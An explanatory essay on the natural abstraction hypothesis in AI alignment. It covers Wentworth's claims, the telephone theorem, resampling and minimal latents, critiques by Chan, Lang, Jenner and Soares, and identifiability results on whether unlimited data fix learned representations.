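# Natural abstractions in the limit of unlimited data and in finite training sets

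## What the natural abstraction hypothesis claims

The natural abstraction hypothesis is the conjecture that the physical world allows small summaries that are useful for predicting things far away, and that a wide range of learning systems, from people to neural networks, come to use roughly the same ones. John Wentworth, an independent researcher in AI alignment (the effort to build AI systems that pursue what people intend), stated it in 2021 as an empirical claim and began a project to test it. Most of the mathematics about it describes idealised cases, such as information that persists at unbounded distance, or learners that already agree on the probability of everything they observe. Real networks and people learn from a limited number of examples, and it is unclear how much of the mathematics applies to them.

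An abstraction, in this literature, is a summary of a system that discards most of its detail and keeps the information needed for some set of predictions. A full physical description of a steel gear turning in a gearbox would list a position and a velocity for every atom, or more than 10^23 numbers for a gear of ordinary size. Predicting what the output shaft will do requires the gear's angle and, to look ahead, its speed of rotation, but not the jitter of individual atoms. What can be discarded depends on the prediction, so an engineer worried about overheating would also keep the temperature.

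The theory also relies on the fact that anyone can calculate the gear's rotation speed from any patch of the metal, by dividing the average velocity of the atoms there by the patch's distance from the axis. A patch 2 cm out moving at 0.2 metres per second and a patch 5 cm out moving at 0.5 metres per second both give 10 radians per second. No similar calculation on a patch gives the velocity of a particular atom on the other side of the gear.

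### Wentworth's three claims

Wentworth's 2021 statement of the hypothesis makes three claims. Abstractability is the claim that, for most systems, the information relevant far away has many fewer dimensions than the system itself. Convergence is the claim that a wide variety of learning systems learn approximately the same summaries. Human-compatibility is the claim that people use these summaries in everyday thought and language. Wentworth treated abstractability and human-compatibility as questions for experiment. For convergence, he hoped for theorems about which systems learn which abstractions in which environments, but he did not yet know what those theorems should be.

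The standard argument for abstractability concerns a box of gas. As Wentworth explains in *The Plan 2025 Update*, every collision between molecules multiplies an observer's uncertainty about their velocities. Soon even a very precise measurement of the starting state is useless for prediction, except for what it reveals about the total energy, the number of molecules and the volume of the box, which stay fixed. A human, an alien and a superintelligence would therefore all be left with the same few quantities.

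The argument depends on the gas and hardly at all on the observer, so it applies to very different minds. It gives less support to the claim that those minds will converge on the same abstractions. A given learner might not find these quantities even though nothing else about the gas is worth knowing, or it might store them as a blend rather than separately. A recent critique, *An Ontology of Representations Limits of Universality*, disputes even the gas example, arguing that the step from molecules to these large-scale variables already involves substantive choices.

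The claim is also vague about which learning systems it covers. When asked about this in 2022 on episode 15 of AXRP, an alignment research podcast, Wentworth said that the mathematics did not yet address it.

### Information, latent variables and data

To state the hypothesis precisely, we need some terms from information theory and statistics. Suppose the gear sits in a closed box and turns clockwise or anticlockwise with equal probability. Two sensors on the outside each read the direction correctly 90 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent.

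*Mutual information* measures, in bits, how much knowing one variable reveals about another. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. A perfect sensor would carry 1 bit about the direction. A sensor that is right 90 per cent of the time carries about 0.53 bits, and one that reads at random carries none. The sensors also carry information about each other. They agree 82 per cent of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), which gives about 0.32 bits.

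Now someone opens the box and finds the gear turning clockwise. The second sensor will read "clockwise" with probability 0.9 whatever the first one reads, so the first reading no longer helps predict the second. The sensors are *conditionally independent* given the direction. Once the direction is known, the mutual information between their readings drops from 0.32 bits to zero.

With the box shut, the direction is a *latent variable*, an unobserved quantity that a model uses to explain the observed ones. An observer who has only two columns of readings can explain their 82 per cent agreement by assuming a hidden direction that each sensor reports with 90 per cent accuracy. But a model in which the first sensor is always right and the second is right 82 per cent of the time fits the readings equally well. Two observers can therefore agree on the probability of every reading and still disagree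 about what explains them. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) considers two agents that have converged on the same predictions but may hold different latent variables, and gives conditions under which one agent's variables translate into the other's.

Agreement on the probabilities is itself a strong assumption. A *training set* is the finite list of examples from which a system learns. The *population distribution* is the probability distribution those examples are assumed to come from. In the population of gearbox runs, exactly half are clockwise. A training set of ten runs contains exactly five clockwise ones only about a quarter of the time, and a learner that gets seven clockwise runs out of ten cannot tell whether the 70 per cent reflects the gear or chance. The observed proportion settles at the true one only with unlimited runs.

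A finite training set can leave most of a function undetermined. *7.6 Limitations*, a section of a textbook on artificial intelligence, shows this by counting. A yes-or-no function of m yes-or-no inputs needs an answer for each of 2^m possible cases, and a training set of n different cases fixes n of those answers. With ten inputs there are 1,024 cases, so a hundred different examples leave 924 answers free. The data alone can't determine these, so the learner needs a bias, meaning a preference among the functions that fit the data equally well. The most common choice is to prefer simpler functions.

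Wentworth's argument from child language, also in AXRP, addresses this gap. A baby can learn the word "apple" from one or two examples. By his rough count, picking out the right classifier from all possible functions on a one-megabyte image would take about 2^1,000,000 labelled examples. So babies must already have some sense of which groupings a word might refer to, and natural abstractions would supply those groupings. The argument shows that people share a strong bias. It is weaker evidence that the bias comes from the structure of the world, since babies have the same kind of brain as the adults who coined the words. Neural networks are a better test because they don't have that kind of brain.

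### The finer division into eight claims

In 2023 Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner separated two claims that discussions of the hypothesis had often conflated. The universality claim is about what learning systems have in common. The redundant information claim is about information that can be recovered from many different parts of a system, like the speed of the gear. They divided each into four narrower claims.

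| Claim | Content | In the case of the gear |
|---|---|---|
| 1a | Most learning systems use subsets of one small pool of information | Some track speed and some temperature; none tracks the thermal motion of one chosen atom |
| 1b | The abstractions in use form a roughly discrete set | Speed and temperature are in the set; arbitrary blends of the two are not |
| 1c | General-purpose learning systems can all learn the same abstractions | A system that has only ever needed speed could pick up temperature |
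| 1d | Humans and machine learning models both use abstractions from this set | An engineer and a network trained on gearboxes both use speed |
| 2a | Natural abstractions are functions of redundant information | Any patch of metal yields the speed |
| 2b | Resampling, or a minimal latent variable, defines redundancy mathematically | Redraw the atoms' velocities a few at a time, and the speed survives |
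| 2c | Most information in our universe is not redundant | Almost everything about the atoms is local detail |
| 2d | Locality, noise and chaos are the main reasons for this | Atoms affect only their neighbours directly, and noise swamps the details on the way out |

Much of the hypothesis depends on claim 1b. A learner that can track speed ω and temperature T could just as well track the single quantity ω^α·T^β, and varying the exponents α and β gives a continuous family of summaries. If different learners used different summaries from that family, no two would mean quite the same thing by any concept, and a few examples would never be enough to show which concept someone had in mind. Wentworth holds that no natural abstraction lies arbitrarily close to "tree" without being "tree", though he allows that one mind may draw finer distinctions than another.

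Differences between human cultures challenge this. Traditional navigators in the Caroline Islands of Micronesia steer by imagining a third island off to the side of the route and tracking its position against the stars. Some Western anthropologists mistook the third island for an emergency refuge, and the navigators found it very hard to make sense of bird's-eye charts, even though both groups had the same brains and crossed the same kind of sea. Wentworth's general answer to such cases is that tools and goals influence which abstractions a mind picks, while the environment determines which ones are available. This answer protects 1b but makes 1c harder to defend, because two minds that pick different abstractions from the same set share concepts only in the sense that each could learn the other's.

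The second group of claims does not explain why learners would prefer the unblended quantities. Under Claim 2a, being a function of redundant information is necessary for being a natural abstraction, but not sufficient. The blend ω^α·T^β meets this condition just as speed does, because both ω and T can be measured from any patch of the gear, so something other than redundancy has to explain the preference.

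Claim 2b defines redundancy precisely in two ways. The first is to repeatedly resample parts of the system at random, conditional on the rest, and count as redundant whatever information survives many rounds. The second is to find the smallest latent variable given which the parts are independent of one another. *Natural Latents: The Concepts* illustrates such a variable with two drawings. Alice draws random green and purple lines and copies only the green ones for Bob, who adds purple lines of his own. The drawings share only the green lines, so once those are known, Alice's drawing doesn't help predict the rest of Bob's. Wentworth told Chan, Lang and Jenner that he was less confident of 2b than of most of the other claims. The telephone theorem, the best-known theorem in the area, concerns information that survives over unlimited distance.

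### Why interpretability researchers care

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to work out what the numbers inside a trained network represent. If universality holds, a capable network contains a representation of "tree" that corresponds to the human concept, so researchers have to match the two, and what they learn about one network should help them interpret the next. Wentworth is also interested in getting AI systems to act on human values. People care about trees, clothes and other people, and hardly ever about quantum fields, so anyone who wants a system to act on those values first has to find the things people care about among the system's own concepts. If universality fails, researchers would need to build a translation for each system or train systems to use human concepts.

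Good performance does not guarantee a match. On AXRP, Wentworth gave the example of a system that encrypts its input, works on the encrypted version and decrypts the result. Such a system could behave optimally even though its intermediate steps look like noise. Mutual information cannot distinguish it from a system that works on the plain input, because a reversibly encrypted copy carries as many bits about the original as a plain copy does. Wentworth expects shared structure to arise because training favours solutions that keep working when the parameters or the data change slightly. This is a conjecture, and comparisons of separately trained networks have so far given it mixed support.

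### What a learner has met

Someone who has spent a whole life on an island near the equator may have no concept of snow. Wentworth does not count this against the hypothesis, because the islander would recognise snow as a distinct kind of thing after seeing very few examples. The islander has the ability that claim 1c requires and lacks only the data. Wentworth thinks indifference can have the same effect, so an alien that observed the Earth but cared about nothing on its surface would probably have no concept of a tree.

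The reply is reasonable, but it turns the hypothesis into a claim about the abstractions people would learn from suitable data, and someone has to specify which data are suitable. The islander and a Norwegian do not currently use the same abstractions. A machine learner, like the islander, may have no data on rare things. If one photograph in a thousand shows snow, about 90 per cent of randomly drawn training sets of a hundred photographs will contain no snow.

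A natural abstraction could be what learners would reach with unlimited data, or what different learners have in common after training on a particular finite set. *An Ontology of Representations Limits of Universality* considers the defence that networks trained on narrow collections may differ, but that the differences should disappear in the limit as photographs, satellite images, medical scans and protein structures are pooled. It answers that the pooled data would still be the product of human instruments and human choices about what to record, so agreement on them need not reflect the world apart from those choices. Any experiment has to use finite data. *The Plan 2025 Update*, for example, proposes training networks of several architectures on several datasets and looking for convergence in what they represent. The two definitions can give different verdicts on snow, and on anything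 else that a training set leaves out.

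## Limits of distance and repeated resampling in the theorems

The best-known theorem about natural abstractions is the Telephone Theorem, which Wentworth published in 2021. It is named after the party game in which players whisper a message down a line and little of it reaches the end. The theorem concerns a *Markov chain*, a sequence of variables X₀, X₁, X₂ and so on in which each one depends on the earlier ones only through its immediate predecessor. In the game, the tenth player hears only the ninth, so anything she learns about the original message comes through him.

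Physical systems are full of such chains because physics is local. A toaster warms a thermometer across the room only through the air in between, and a box of gas at noon affects the same box at one o'clock only through its state at half past twelve. Wentworth proposed drawing nested layers around an object and asking what can still be learned about it from the outer layers. Calculating this by brute force is impractical for all but small systems, because it requires summing over every possible state of everything in between. He hoped theorems would provide a shortcut and make experiments feasible.

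### The telephone theorem

Suppose someone sees only X_t, the variable t steps along the chain. The probabilities they should then assign to each possible starting value, f_t(X_t) = P(X₀ | X_t), are a minimal summary because they keep everything X_t reveals about the start and discard the rest. According to the telephone theorem, these summaries converge as t grows. The proof has four steps.

1. Information about the start cannot grow along the chain, because each variable depends on the start only through its predecessor. So I(X₀; X_{t+1}) ≤ I(X₀; X_t), where I stands for mutual information.
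2. Mutual information cannot fall below zero. If it is finite to begin with, it never rises and has a floor, so it must approach some limit. For any small number ε there is therefore a point beyond which the loss between step t and any later step t + k is less than ε.
3. That loss equals I(X₀; X_t | X_{t+k}), the extra information that X_t gives about the start to someone who already knows X_{t+k}. Far enough along, the extra information is less than ε bits.
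4. When the extra information is tiny, P(X₀ | X_t, X_{t+k}) is close to P(X₀ | X_{t+k}). But it also equals P(X₀ | X_t) exactly, because the later variable adds nothing once the earlier one is known. So f_t(X_t) and f_{t+k}(X_{t+k}) nearly agree.

For example, suppose the message is two fair coin flips, recorded as bits. Each player passes on the first bit unchanged and flips the second with probability 0.01.

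| Steps from the start | Chance that the noisy bit is still right | Bits of information it carries | Total, with the perfect bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 0.92 | 1.92 |
| 10 | 91% | 0.56 | 1.56 |
| 100 | 57% | 0.013 | 1.013 |
| 1,000 | 50% | almost none | 1.000 |

A player ten steps along who hears two 1s should conclude that the first bit was certainly a 1 and the second was a 1 with probability 0.91. After a hundred steps, the second probability is 0.57, and it keeps falling towards one half. The information lost per step shrinks, as the proof requires, from about 0.027 bits at the eleventh step to about 0.0005 bits at the hundred-and-first. In the limit, only the perfect bit remains. But a player ten steps along who kept only the perfect bit would discard more than a third of the available information.

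Wentworth's informal version of the theorem is that, in the long run, information is either perfectly conserved or completely lost, and that only *deterministic constraints* conserve it. A deterministic constraint is a quantity that takes exactly the same value in one layer as in the next, like the first bit. But Wentworth pointed out that the match only has to become exact in the limit. In his example, someone cuts two new pieces of string to the length of an old one, with a small random error in each, and throws the old one away. They then cut two copies of each new piece, and keep repeating this. No quantity matches exactly between one generation and the next, but the number of pieces doubles each time, so each generation adds a smaller error to the average length. If a single cut has a typical error of 1 mm, the average is off by about 0.7 mm in the first generation and by only about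 1 mm after endless generations, so information about the original string survives indefinitely without any exact constraint.

The theorem also puts no limit on the size of the summary. It holds for a chain that copies everything perfectly, and the "summary" is then the whole starting state. So the theorem does not establish abstractability, the claim that the information relevant far away has few dimensions. Wentworth once wrote that his results had basically proved that claim, though he also noted there that they had not yet addressed dimension. When Chan, Lang and Jenner objected, he agreed that he had been overexcited. His experience of physics had led him to treat exact constraints as few, which he now thought was arguably untrue in general.

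### Redundant information

The telephone theorem needs a series of layers, and different choices of layers can give different summaries. Wentworth avoided this choice by looking for information available from many parts of a system at once.

Resampling starts with variables X₁ to X_N that have a known joint distribution, and an actual value for each. Each step picks one variable at random and replaces its value with a new one drawn from its distribution given the current values of all the others. The *redundant information*, I(X⁰; X^∞), is the information about the original values that remains in the limit of infinitely many steps. Statisticians call this procedure Gibbs sampling and use it to draw samples from complicated distributions. They usually want the influence of the starting values to disappear as soon as possible, but Wentworth is interested in how it persists.

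In the gear, the newly drawn velocities in a patch must average to the rotation speed, which the other patches determine, but resampling permanently erases the jitter of the individual atoms in the patch.

A coin and a written record of how it landed make a simpler case. If the record is always right, resampling never loses the result, because the coin and the record each determine the other. If the record is wrong 10 per cent of the time, each redraw adds a chance of error, and after ten redraws the latest value agrees with the original record only about 55 per cent of the time.

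The unreliable record is typical. In a finite system where every combination of values has nonzero probability, endless resampling erases all information about the starting values, so the redundant information is exactly zero. In a large system this can take extremely long, often a time exponential in the number of variables, so much of the information persists in practice. Wentworth therefore considered systems with infinitely many variables.

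This makes the order of the limits matter. Suppose 10,000 people measure a stick, each with a typical error of 1 mm, and resampling alternates between redrawing the length from the measurements and redrawing the measurements from the length. Each redraw shifts the estimate by about 0.01 mm in a random direction. The drift grows with the square root of the number of redraws, so it reaches about 0.1 mm after 100 redraws, 1 mm after 10,000 and 10 mm after a million. The length is therefore preserved indefinitely if the number of measurements goes to infinity first, but lost if the number of redraws does. Wentworth wrote that he was handling such subtleties mainly by ignoring them and hoping that a mathematician would clean up later.

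### Minimal latents

The other definition of redundancy uses the *minimal latent*, the smallest latent variable that makes all the observed variables independent of one another. "Smallest" means that any other latent variable that does this includes all the information the minimal one has about the observed variables.

One argument that a minimal latent contains only redundant information starts with two variables. X₁ is itself a latent that makes them independent, because once X₁ is known, X₂ adds no information about it. The same is true of X₂, so the minimal latent can contain only information found in both. With N variables, any N − 1 of them can serve as a latent, so the minimal latent can be recovered after dropping any single variable. Resampling that variable therefore leaves the minimal latent unchanged.

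A minimal latent often does not exist. With the two sensors on the closed gearbox, all four combinations of readings can occur, so no fact about the readings can be worked out with certainty from each sensor alone. A minimal latent would therefore have to be empty, but an empty latent does not make the sensors independent, because they still tend to agree.

Wentworth's repair again relies on infinity. For systems with infinitely many variables, he relaxed the condition so that, given the latent, any finite group of variables need only be nearly independent of all but finitely many others. In the gearbox example, the majority reading of eleven such sensors gives the right direction 99.97 per cent of the time. With infinitely many sensors, the majority is certain to be right, and removing any finite number of them does not change this, so the direction meets the relaxed condition.

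### Which connections have proofs

Information that travels far, information that survives resampling, and the minimal latent look like different ideas. Wentworth counted their apparent agreement among his main mathematical evidence that he was on the right track. The strength of that evidence depends on the arguments connecting the three ideas, and most of those arguments are only sketches.

Chan, Lang and Jenner wrote out a full proof of the telephone theorem in 2023, about a year and a half after Wentworth's own sketch. They only sketched a proof of its connection to resampling, and were not certain that the sketch could become a proof. It argues that information can travel through many layers only if each layer determines it, so resampling a variable in one layer leaves the information intact in the others. They also found it unclear in what sense the resampled values converge, which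 leaves X^∞ without an exact definition. They considered the argument about minimal latents informal too. Each argument aims to show that the redundant information contains one kind of abstraction. Wentworth expected redundancy and minimal latents to be equivalent in general, but he had no proof.

One proposed connection failed outright. An *exponential family* is a class of distributions for which a fixed number of totals can summarise any amount of data. For a normal distribution, the sum of the measurements and the sum of their squares are enough to estimate the mean and variance, however many measurements there are. A theorem of Koopman, Pitman and Darmois connects such short summaries to the exponential form. Wentworth generalised it to systems in which each variable interacts directly with only a few others. If a short summary of such a system contains all the information the system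 carries about its parameters, then most of the distribution has the exponential form, with a limited number of exceptions.

He hoped to apply this to resampling by treating the original values as the parameters, the resampled values as the data and the redundant information as the short summary. Abstractions would then have had a compact mathematical form that a computer could search for. The argument needed the resampled distribution to break up into small factors in a particular way, and in 2022 he mentioned a proof. He later told Chan, Lang and Jenner that the proof was wrong and that he thought there was an 80 per cent chance the whole statement was false. The generalised theorem is still valid, but no theorem connects it to natural abstractions.

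Redundancy also depends on how one divides up the system. Suppose two particles are always found together, either 1 metre to the left of a mark or 1 metre to the right. Their two positions share one bit of redundant information, because either position gives the other. But there is no redundancy if we describe the system by the pair's centre of mass and the distance between the particles, because the distance is always zero. Physicists use both descriptions. When the three critics raised this problem, Wentworth answered that the local structure of physics strongly favours some ways of dividing up the world, and that this should be enough for different minds to converge. One of the critics replied that the centre of mass seemed a perfectly reasonable variable to use. Preferring local variables rules out bizarre descriptions, but it does not obviously settle which of the sensible ones to use.

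### Abstractions at finite distances

Chan, Lang and Jenner's most important objection is that the theorems concern infinite limits, while most interesting abstractions are useful only at finite distances. A gear's speed matters to someone a few feet away, but noise erases that information before it reaches another galaxy, and by the heat death of the universe nothing about the gear will matter. Defining abstractions as information that survives indefinitely would therefore exclude the gear's speed, the standard example of a natural abstraction.

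In the two-bit message example, even very rare copying errors change the limit. Suppose the "perfect" bit flips once in a million steps. After 1,000 steps it still carries 0.99 bits, and a player at that distance would hardly notice the difference. After ten million steps it carries practically nothing, and the limiting summary, which used to contain one bit, is now empty. The limit in this chain separates a perfect copy from a nearly perfect one, but a player a thousand steps away needs to tell a nearly perfect copy from a poor one.

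The three authors see finite distances as raising questions that the existing theorems do not address, such as whether the world has distinct levels of abstraction or whether each level blends gradually into the next. The modified chain has something like a distinct level, since the total information stays close to one bit between a few hundred and a few thousand steps. If the bits of a longer message had error rates spread evenly between one in a hundred and one in a million, the total would decline smoothly, with no obvious place to separate one level from the next.

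Wentworth completely agreed with the objection and said that finite systems had been a major focus of his work for the previous couple of months. He defended his informal style by explaining that finite approximations were clearly the right approach, but he had not yet known how best to handle them. He had therefore written proof sketches at about the level of precision he expected to carry over, rather than polish proofs in a setting he thought was wrong. One of the critics sympathised but said that this had not been clear from Wentworth's posts, which gave the impression that much of the theoretical work was already done. The critic thought most of the work would be turning the ideas into substantial statements about finite systems.

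Wentworth told the three authors about one result that does apply to finite systems. Let Y be some quantity of interest and X₁ to X_n the variables that carry information about it. If we remove the variables one at a time, always choosing the one whose removal loses the most information about Y, the total loss cannot exceed the entropy of Y, the number of bits needed to know Y completely. If Y has 10 bits of entropy and there are 1,000 variables, then at some stage even the largest possible loss from removing one variable is at most 0.01 bits, so any single remaining variable is almost dispensable. The hope is that interesting abstractions are found at such plateaus. The result does not guarantee this, because the plateau might come only when the remaining variables contain no information about Y.

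Finite results have been hard to get right. The original resampling argument involved infinitely many redraws and observations, and proving a bound for one redraw with two observations took two attempts. In August 2025, *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)*, by Wentworth and Lorell, presented such a bound, allowing for small errors. It considers a latent variable about which either of two observations gives nearly as much information as both together. Intuitively, redrawing the latent from one observation alone should leave this property nearly intact. Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood found a mistake in the proof and a counterexample in which the error after the redraw was more than ten times the larger of the original errors. About two months after the first attempt, *Resampling Conserves Redundancy & Mediation (Approximately) Under the Jensen-Shannon Divergence* offered a new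 proof that uses a different measure of error.

### Soares's review

Nate Soares, who had pursued a similar idea at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reviewed Wentworth's work in 2023 after long conversations with him. He thought the intuitions were good and the mathematics oversold. He focused on the resampling version, in which sufficiently distant variables provide no information about a given quantity beyond what the redundant information already contains. Soares proposed a counterexample in which the sequence of "distant" variables kept repeating the same one. Wentworth answered that the variables all had to be different, which means there must be infinitely many of them. Soares then constructed an infinite system in which the mutual information was not the limit of its values in finite approximations, and Wentworth accepted the point. Soares also objected that the world contains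 only finitely many windows, and questioned how the theorem could then explain the concept of a window.

Wentworth had said he was aiming for a physicist's standard of rigour. Soares replied that physicists often use equations that work well in finite cases and cause trouble only at infinity, whereas this theorem works at infinity and is uninteresting in every finite case. This criticism seems fair to the theorem as it stood. The stick example does have an easily seen approximate finite version, since with 10,000 measurements the length barely changes over 100 redraws. But the theorem provides no way to choose how many redraws to allow.

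Soares's other main criticism was that the exponential-family result assumes a short summary of the data exists, when he thought the existence of such summaries was what needed explaining. Having few underlying parameters does not guarantee a short summary. The centre of a Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with very heavy tails, is a single number, yet in general only the full list of measurements preserves everything they reveal about it. Wentworth agreed that this was a large gap and said he had not been giving it enough attention.

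Wentworth later replied to the review that the conversations had taken place when his estimate of how widely the mathematics applied was at a peak. He had underestimated how hard it would be to extend the results to finite approximations, although he doubted that this explained the whole difference in their perceptions. Soares thought that someone could plausibly repair the theorem, but he guessed that a definition loose enough to include windows would also include a great many other abstractions. He also guessed that which ones a mind used would depend heavily on its architecture, training and objectives.

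### The distribution is known from the start

The telephone theorem takes the number of steps along a chain to infinity, and the other arguments take the number of redraws or variables to infinity. None of these limits concerns the amount of training data, since in every case the probabilities are given in advance and no learner has to estimate them. The theory of natural latents allows for small errors in finite systems, but it also assumes that learning has finished, since the two agents that Wentworth and Lorell consider already make the same predictions.

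Suppose a learner has to estimate the error rates in the two-bit message, and has watched players pass on the first bit 1,000 times without seeing a mistake. The copying may be perfect, but an error rate of one in a thousand would also produce a clean record about 37 per cent of the time. At that rate, only 0.013 bits of information about the first bit would be left after 1,000 steps. The learner therefore cannot tell from its data whether the first bit is worth keeping at that distance. The theorem gives a definite answer because it takes the error rate as known.

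## What a learner converges to with unlimited data

With unlimited records of the message game, a learner would know the error rate exactly. This suggests that we could define an abstraction as what a learner's internal summary approaches when we train that same learner on more and more examples from one population.

A learner here means a fixed architecture, objective, optimiser and random seed. Training it on n examples drawn from the population distribution produces a model that turns any input x into a list of internal numbers, the *representation* R_n(x). If R_n approaches a function as n grows without bound, that function is the learner's *limit abstraction*.

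Any claim about what a learner approaches in the limit must specify which relabellings count as no change. For example, Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020) point out in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* that exchanging two neurons in a hidden layer, along with their connections, changes a network's parameters but not the function it computes.

Several other quantities can also go to infinity, and the answer can depend on which of them grows first.

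| Limit | What grows | What it would settle |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | Steps between source and observer | Which bit of a message survives endless copying |
| Redraws | Rounds of resampling | Whether the length of a stick survives them |
| Number of variables | Parts of the system that carry the information | Whether endless sensors fix the gear's direction |
| Training examples | Draws from the population | What a learner makes of the gearbox after endless runs |
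| Training time | Passes over the same examples | Where the network's parameters stop moving, if they do |
| Model size | Neurons or parameters | What a network without limits on capacity would represent |

With more training examples, a learner can discover the probabilities that are given in the first three limits. Three things can go wrong as the number of examples grows without bound: the representation may never converge, it may converge to one that depends on which examples were drawn, or different learners may converge to different representations.

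### When the summary never settles

In *On the Learnability of Physical Concepts*, Achille and Soatto (2022) treat a learner as a function from datasets to encodings of a concept, and say it understands the concept if, after finitely many observations, it reaches a correct encoding and never changes it again. Gold's 1967 method achieves this by going through a numbered list of candidate concepts and always holding the first one that fits every observation so far. If the true concept is on the list and the observations would eventually rule out every incorrect candidate, the learner discards a finite number of candidates and then stops changing its answer.

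However, the true concept has to be on the list. A *mixture model* explains data as coming from several groups, each with its own distribution, and biologists use such models to count the cell types in a sample. A Bayesian version starts with a probability for each possible number of groups and updates these probabilities on the data. If the groups really have the shape the model assumes, the probability concentrates on the true number as the data grow. Cai, Campbell and Broderick (2020) proved in *Finite mixture models do not reliably learn the number of components* that if the assumed shape is even slightly wrong, the probability of any particular finite number of groups goes to zero, so the inferred number grows without bound.

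A rough calculation shows why. Suppose the data come from one group with a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than a normal (Gaussian) distribution, but the model allows only Gaussian groups. The best single Gaussian then fits worse than the true distribution by about 0.1 bits per data point. A second Gaussian recovers part of this but adds three numbers to fit (a mean, a width and a share of the data), for which a standard approximation gives a penalty of about 1.5 × log₂ n bits, where n is the number of data points. With 50 points, the total misfit is about 5 bits and the penalty about 8, so one group is the better explanation. With 10,000 points, the misfit is about 1,000 bits and the penalty only 20, so a second Gaussian is worthwhile. Two Gaussians still don't match a Laplace distribution exactly, so with enough data a third becomes worthwhile, then a fourth.

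The proof has two parts. First, the model's overall distribution converges to the true one. This requires that mixtures of the assumed shape can approximate the true distribution arbitrarily closely, and that the prior gives some probability to the close approximations. Second, for any fixed k, mixtures of at most k groups cannot get arbitrarily close to the true distribution, so their posterior probability goes to zero. The proof also requires some technical conditions, which Gaussians with unknown means and variances satisfy.

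With more data, the predictions therefore keep improving while the inferred number of groups gets less accurate. In simulations with 50 to 10,000 data points, Cai and colleagues found that this number settled on the right answer for Gaussian groups but kept rising for Laplace groups. It also kept rising when 99 per cent of the data came from two Gaussian groups and 1 per cent from a Laplace distribution. Counting the contamination as a third group doesn't solve the problem, because the theorem also rules out stopping at three. With gene-expression data from mouse brain cells, a sample of 100 of the 3,008 cells gave the accepted number of cell types, and larger samples gave more. Capping the number of groups doesn't help, because the probability then typically concentrates at the cap.

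*Bayesian nonparametric mixture inconsistency for the number of components* (2022), which restates the result, says that the assumed shape of the groups is often, and perhaps always, misspecified in practice. An analyst could recover a sensible number of groups by merging those that almost completely overlap, but this requires a rule for how different two groups must be, and even unlimited data would not determine that rule. Cai and colleagues allow that the inferred number may still be useful for a finite sample, provided the analyst accounts for its dependence on sample size.

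### Rotated latent variables

Even when a model has exactly the right form, its latent variables may not be determined. Suppose that speed and temperature vary independently from one run of a gearbox to the next. On suitable scales, each follows a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. Call them z₁ and z₂. Some process F turns them into the sensor record, x = F(z₁, z₂). Now define two blends:

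u = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and v = (z₂ − z₁)/√2.

On a graph of z₁ against z₂, this rotates the axes by 45 degrees. The joint distribution of two independent standard normal variables is round, so the rotation doesn't change it, and u and v are also independent standard normal variables. A second model can start with u and v, compute z₁ and z₂ from them, and then apply F. It gives every possible sensor record the same probability as the first model.

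The two models still describe the gearbox differently. Warming it without changing its speed alters one latent variable in the first model but both in the second, where raising z₂ from 0 to 1 raises u and v by about 0.71 each. No number of runs can favour either model, and any other angle would fit the data equally well, so there is a continuous family of such models. Unlimited data therefore do not solve the problem of blended summaries that threatened claim 1b in this example. Claim 1a is unaffected, because u and v together carry exactly the same information as z₁ and z₂.

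*Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) proves that the trick also works without the roundness of the normal distribution. A representation is *disentangled* if each underlying factor, such as speed, has its own part of the representation. The theorem says that for any two or more independent latent variables with a probability density, infinitely many invertible functions mix every variable into every other and leave the joint distribution unchanged. The proof constructs one as follows.

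1. Replace each variable by the probability of a value no larger than it. The results are independent and uniform between 0 and 1.
2. Stretch each of these into a standard normal variable.
3. Rotate the normal variables by a matrix with no zero entries, so that each new variable depends on all the old ones.
4. Undo steps 2 and 1, which restores the original distributions.

A learner that sees only the observations cannot tell the original variables from the mixed ones, since both give equally good models. Whatever it learns must therefore be entangled with respect to at least one of the two.

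Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models on seven image datasets with known factors, using six methods designed to produce disentangled representations. Random seeds and training settings seemed to matter more than the choice of method. The researchers found no reliable way to identify the well-disentangled models without labels for the true factors. The datasets were finite, so the experiment does not test the limit directly, but the results are what one would expect if the data do not determine a single representation.

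### Assumptions that restore identifiability

A model is *identifiable* if unlimited data would determine a single internal description, up to a stated kind of relabelling. The theorem of Locatello and colleagues applies to arbitrary processes for generating data, and they stress that real processes may have structure a learner can exploit. To exploit it, the learner must favour certain solutions, and the process generating the data must match that preference.

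One such assumption restricts how the latent variables combine. In linear independent component analysis, the observations are weighted sums of independent latent variables that are not normally distributed. For example, two independent uniform variables fill a square. If we turn the axes by 45 degrees, the square becomes a diamond, and when one coordinate is extreme, the other must be close to zero, so the rotated variables are not independent. Only the original pair is independent, apart from changes of order, sign and scale. If the observations can be nonlinear functions of the latent variables, the four-step construction works for uniform variables too, and the latent variables again can't be identified.

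Extra information, such as labels for some factors or partial knowledge of what each factor does, can have a similar effect. In a video, the learner can use known relationships between the factors in consecutive frames.

A third way is to change what the model predicts. Roeder and colleagues considered models that give probabilities to labels y for an input x by the rule

p(y | x) ∝ exp(f(x) · g(y)).

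Here f(x) is the network's representation of the input, a list of M numbers, and g(y) is a list of M numbers for each label. The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the products. Many image classifiers have this form, as do language models such as GPT-2 and GPT-3, where the label is the next token (a word or piece of a word).

Suppose two such networks, with representations f and f′, give identical probabilities. They must then agree on the log of the odds between any two labels A and B. Substituting the rule gives

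(g(A) − g(B)) · f(x) = (g′(A) − g′(B)) · f′(x).

Each pair of labels gives one such equation. With M pairs whose differences point in M independent directions, we can solve for one representation in terms of the other. The two are equal up to a linear transformation, f′(x) = A f(x), where A is now an invertible M × M matrix that is the same for every input.

The requirement of enough independent differences is called the *diversity condition*. Meeting it takes at least M + 1 labels for a representation of M numbers. A classifier that only distinguishes cats from dogs, with a representation of two numbers, fails the condition because its predictions depend on only one combination of those numbers, and the other could be anything. Language models meet it easily, since GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens and a representation of around a thousand numbers. In experiments on finite data, Roeder and colleagues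 reported that representations moved closer to linear equivalence with more data, larger networks and more training.

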